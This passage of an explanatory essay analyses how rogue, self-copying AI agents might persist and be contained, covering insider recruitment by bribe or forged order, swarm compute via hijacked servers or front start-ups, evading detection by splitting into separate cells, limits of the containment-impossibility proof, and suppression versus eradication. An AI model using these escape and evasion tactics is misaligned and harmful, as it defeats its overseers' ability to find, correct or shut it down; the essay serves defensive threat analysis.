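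Organisations can also make it harder for an AI to recruit an insider by requiring several people to approve any dangerous step. If an AI had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three people, it would persuade all three only once in a thousand attempts. But the chances would not be independent if the same forged order or bribe worked on everyone.

### A botnet that has to pay for its computing

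Optimists argue that rogue copies would have far less compute than lawful users, would become easier to find as they multiplied, and would face defenders who also have AI systems. A public warning in September 2026 prompted debate about these claims.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) worried that within six months to a year, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take control of the whole internet through a lasting botnet. He wrote that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

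In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said a takeover of the entire internet was nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, said that ordinary botnets cost little to run once they have hijacked their devices, whereas an AI swarm needs models and compute. A company can cut off access to a commercial model, and attackers who use an open-weight model still have to pay for computing. Lee said defenders have never had this kind of control over a botnet.

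Other experts thought a swarm could do great damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said a swarm would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. The NotPetya malware spread this way in 2017, through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and caused about $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate. Amodei's fear of enormous damage is therefore easier to believe than his fear of a complete takeover.

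Lee's leash does constrain AI systems, but not completely. A copy on a hijacked server doesn't pay for its computing. Agents with money could pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, or set up what looks like an ordinary AI start-up. These methods might keep many copies running, though probably not enough to compete with a large AI company.

Comparing total compute also makes the defenders look stronger than they are. If rogue copies had 1% of the world's AI compute, lawful users would have 99 times as much, but they would need most of it for their ordinary work. If they devoted 0.5% of it to defence, the defenders would have only about half as much as the rogue copies. Governments and AI companies could move more compute to defence in an emergency, but this would leave less for paying customers.

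### Does growth give copies away?

More copies do more work, send more messages and make more mistakes. As a made-up example, suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of attracting an investigator's attention. A single copy would probably go unnoticed for more than a year. But if the number of copies started at one and doubled every nine days, there would be an 11% chance that someone had noticed one by the time there were ten, and a 72% chance by the time there were a hundred.

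This works much less well if the copies multiply quickly. If the population doubled every 12 hours, there would be only a 7% chance that someone had noticed it by the time it reached a hundred copies, because most of them would have existed for less than a day. Very fast growth might create new signs, such as a sudden surge in demand for processors, but it would leave little time to respond to them.

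Finding one copy may not lead investigators to the rest, because copies could divide themselves into separate cells with different accounts, hosts and methods. If there were 200 cells and investigators had an independent 97% chance of finding each, they would find 194 on average, but the chance of finding all of them would be about 0.2%. Growth therefore helps defenders keep a population small more than it helps them eliminate it.

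In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. Hugging Face's quick analysis of its logs in July supports this. Defenders can also inspect and repair their own machines before an attack, and a rogue copy can't prevent this from outside. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and owners often take months to install available repairs. If defenders use the same model as the rogue copies, their AI may also share the copies' blind spots or tendencies.

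### What the impossibility proof rules out

Some people think mathematics settles the whole question. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that strict containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible even in theory.

The argument builds on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will finish or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this correctly for every possible program.

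No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would harm people. Suppose such a harm checker existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program causes harm if and only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

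The proof applies to a procedure that must give the right answer about every program. A checker may still be right about many programs, and it can answer "don't know" about the others. An operator who refuses to run those others will reject many harmless programs but never has to solve the halting problem. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved a similar result about detecting computer viruses, and antivirus software has been useful despite this.

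Many limits also require no prediction. Nobody can tell in general whether a program will ever finish, but a cloud company can end every job after 24 hours. If a bank allows an agent 20 payments a day of up to $1,000 each, the agent can't spend more than $20,000 a day, whatever it is planning. The bank only has to count the payments and check each amount against the limit. Expiring permissions and disconnected cables don't depend on predictions either.

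These limits restrict what an agent can do, but they do not guarantee that it is harmless. An agent could use a permitted $900 payment to buy something dangerous. The limits can also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a programming error at the bank or an employee who makes an exception. A highly capable system would look for such failures, and Turing's proof does not show how often it would find one.

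### When a few survivors are tolerable

People have put up with computer viruses for decades. The Conficker infections that nobody cleaned up, for example, did little harm. Sourbut notes that people often have to learn to live with things that spread, such as endemic diseases and established invasive species. The equivalent for AI copies would be suppression, which keeps their number small without removing every copy.

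In Ånestrand's scenario, about 100,000 rogue AIs are running by November 2026, mostly to earn money. Governments can't remove them all without shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they go after the most harmful ones first. Partly as a result, only 3% have destructive goals, but others keep turning destructive. Early in 2027, a more powerful model leaks, and its copies soon make up most of the rogue AI population.

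Nobody has reported a real population of this kind, so the scenario was at least too early. But it shows how suppression can fail even if the number of copies stays the same. The survivors can switch to a better model, which may make a tolerable population dangerous a year later.

The number of surviving copies people can tolerate depends mainly on what one copy could do. The table gives the chance of at least one catastrophe within a year, using made-up risks and assuming that copies act independently.

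| Yearly chance that one copy causes a catastrophe | 1 copy | 1,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in a thousand | 0.1% | 63% | Almost 100% |

In the first row, suppression is good enough, and an internet shutdown would do far more harm than the copies. In the second, the difference between a thousand surviving copies and a hundred thousand matters a great deal. In the third, even one copy is hard to accept, since it would have about a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within a century. If copies cooperate, the risk may rise much faster than the number of copies.

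Even one surviving copy is too many if it can rebuild the population once people stop paying attention. Suppression has to continue indefinitely, so it is a poor choice if companies and governments are likely to lose interest. Eradication would let them stop, but only if no backup survived and nobody could start a new copy. That is impossible to guarantee for an open-weight model, so the realistic aim there is to keep removing new copies faster than they can spread. Eradication makes more sense for a stolen closed model, if responders act before the thief or the AI has passed the weights to others.

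A government that wants to suppress a population of AI copies should remove the most harmful ones as soon as it finds them. If it wants to eradicate the population, it may do better to watch quietly first and then remove all the copies together, as a model provider might do with suspicious accounts. The government would have to choose before it knew how much harm a single copy could do.
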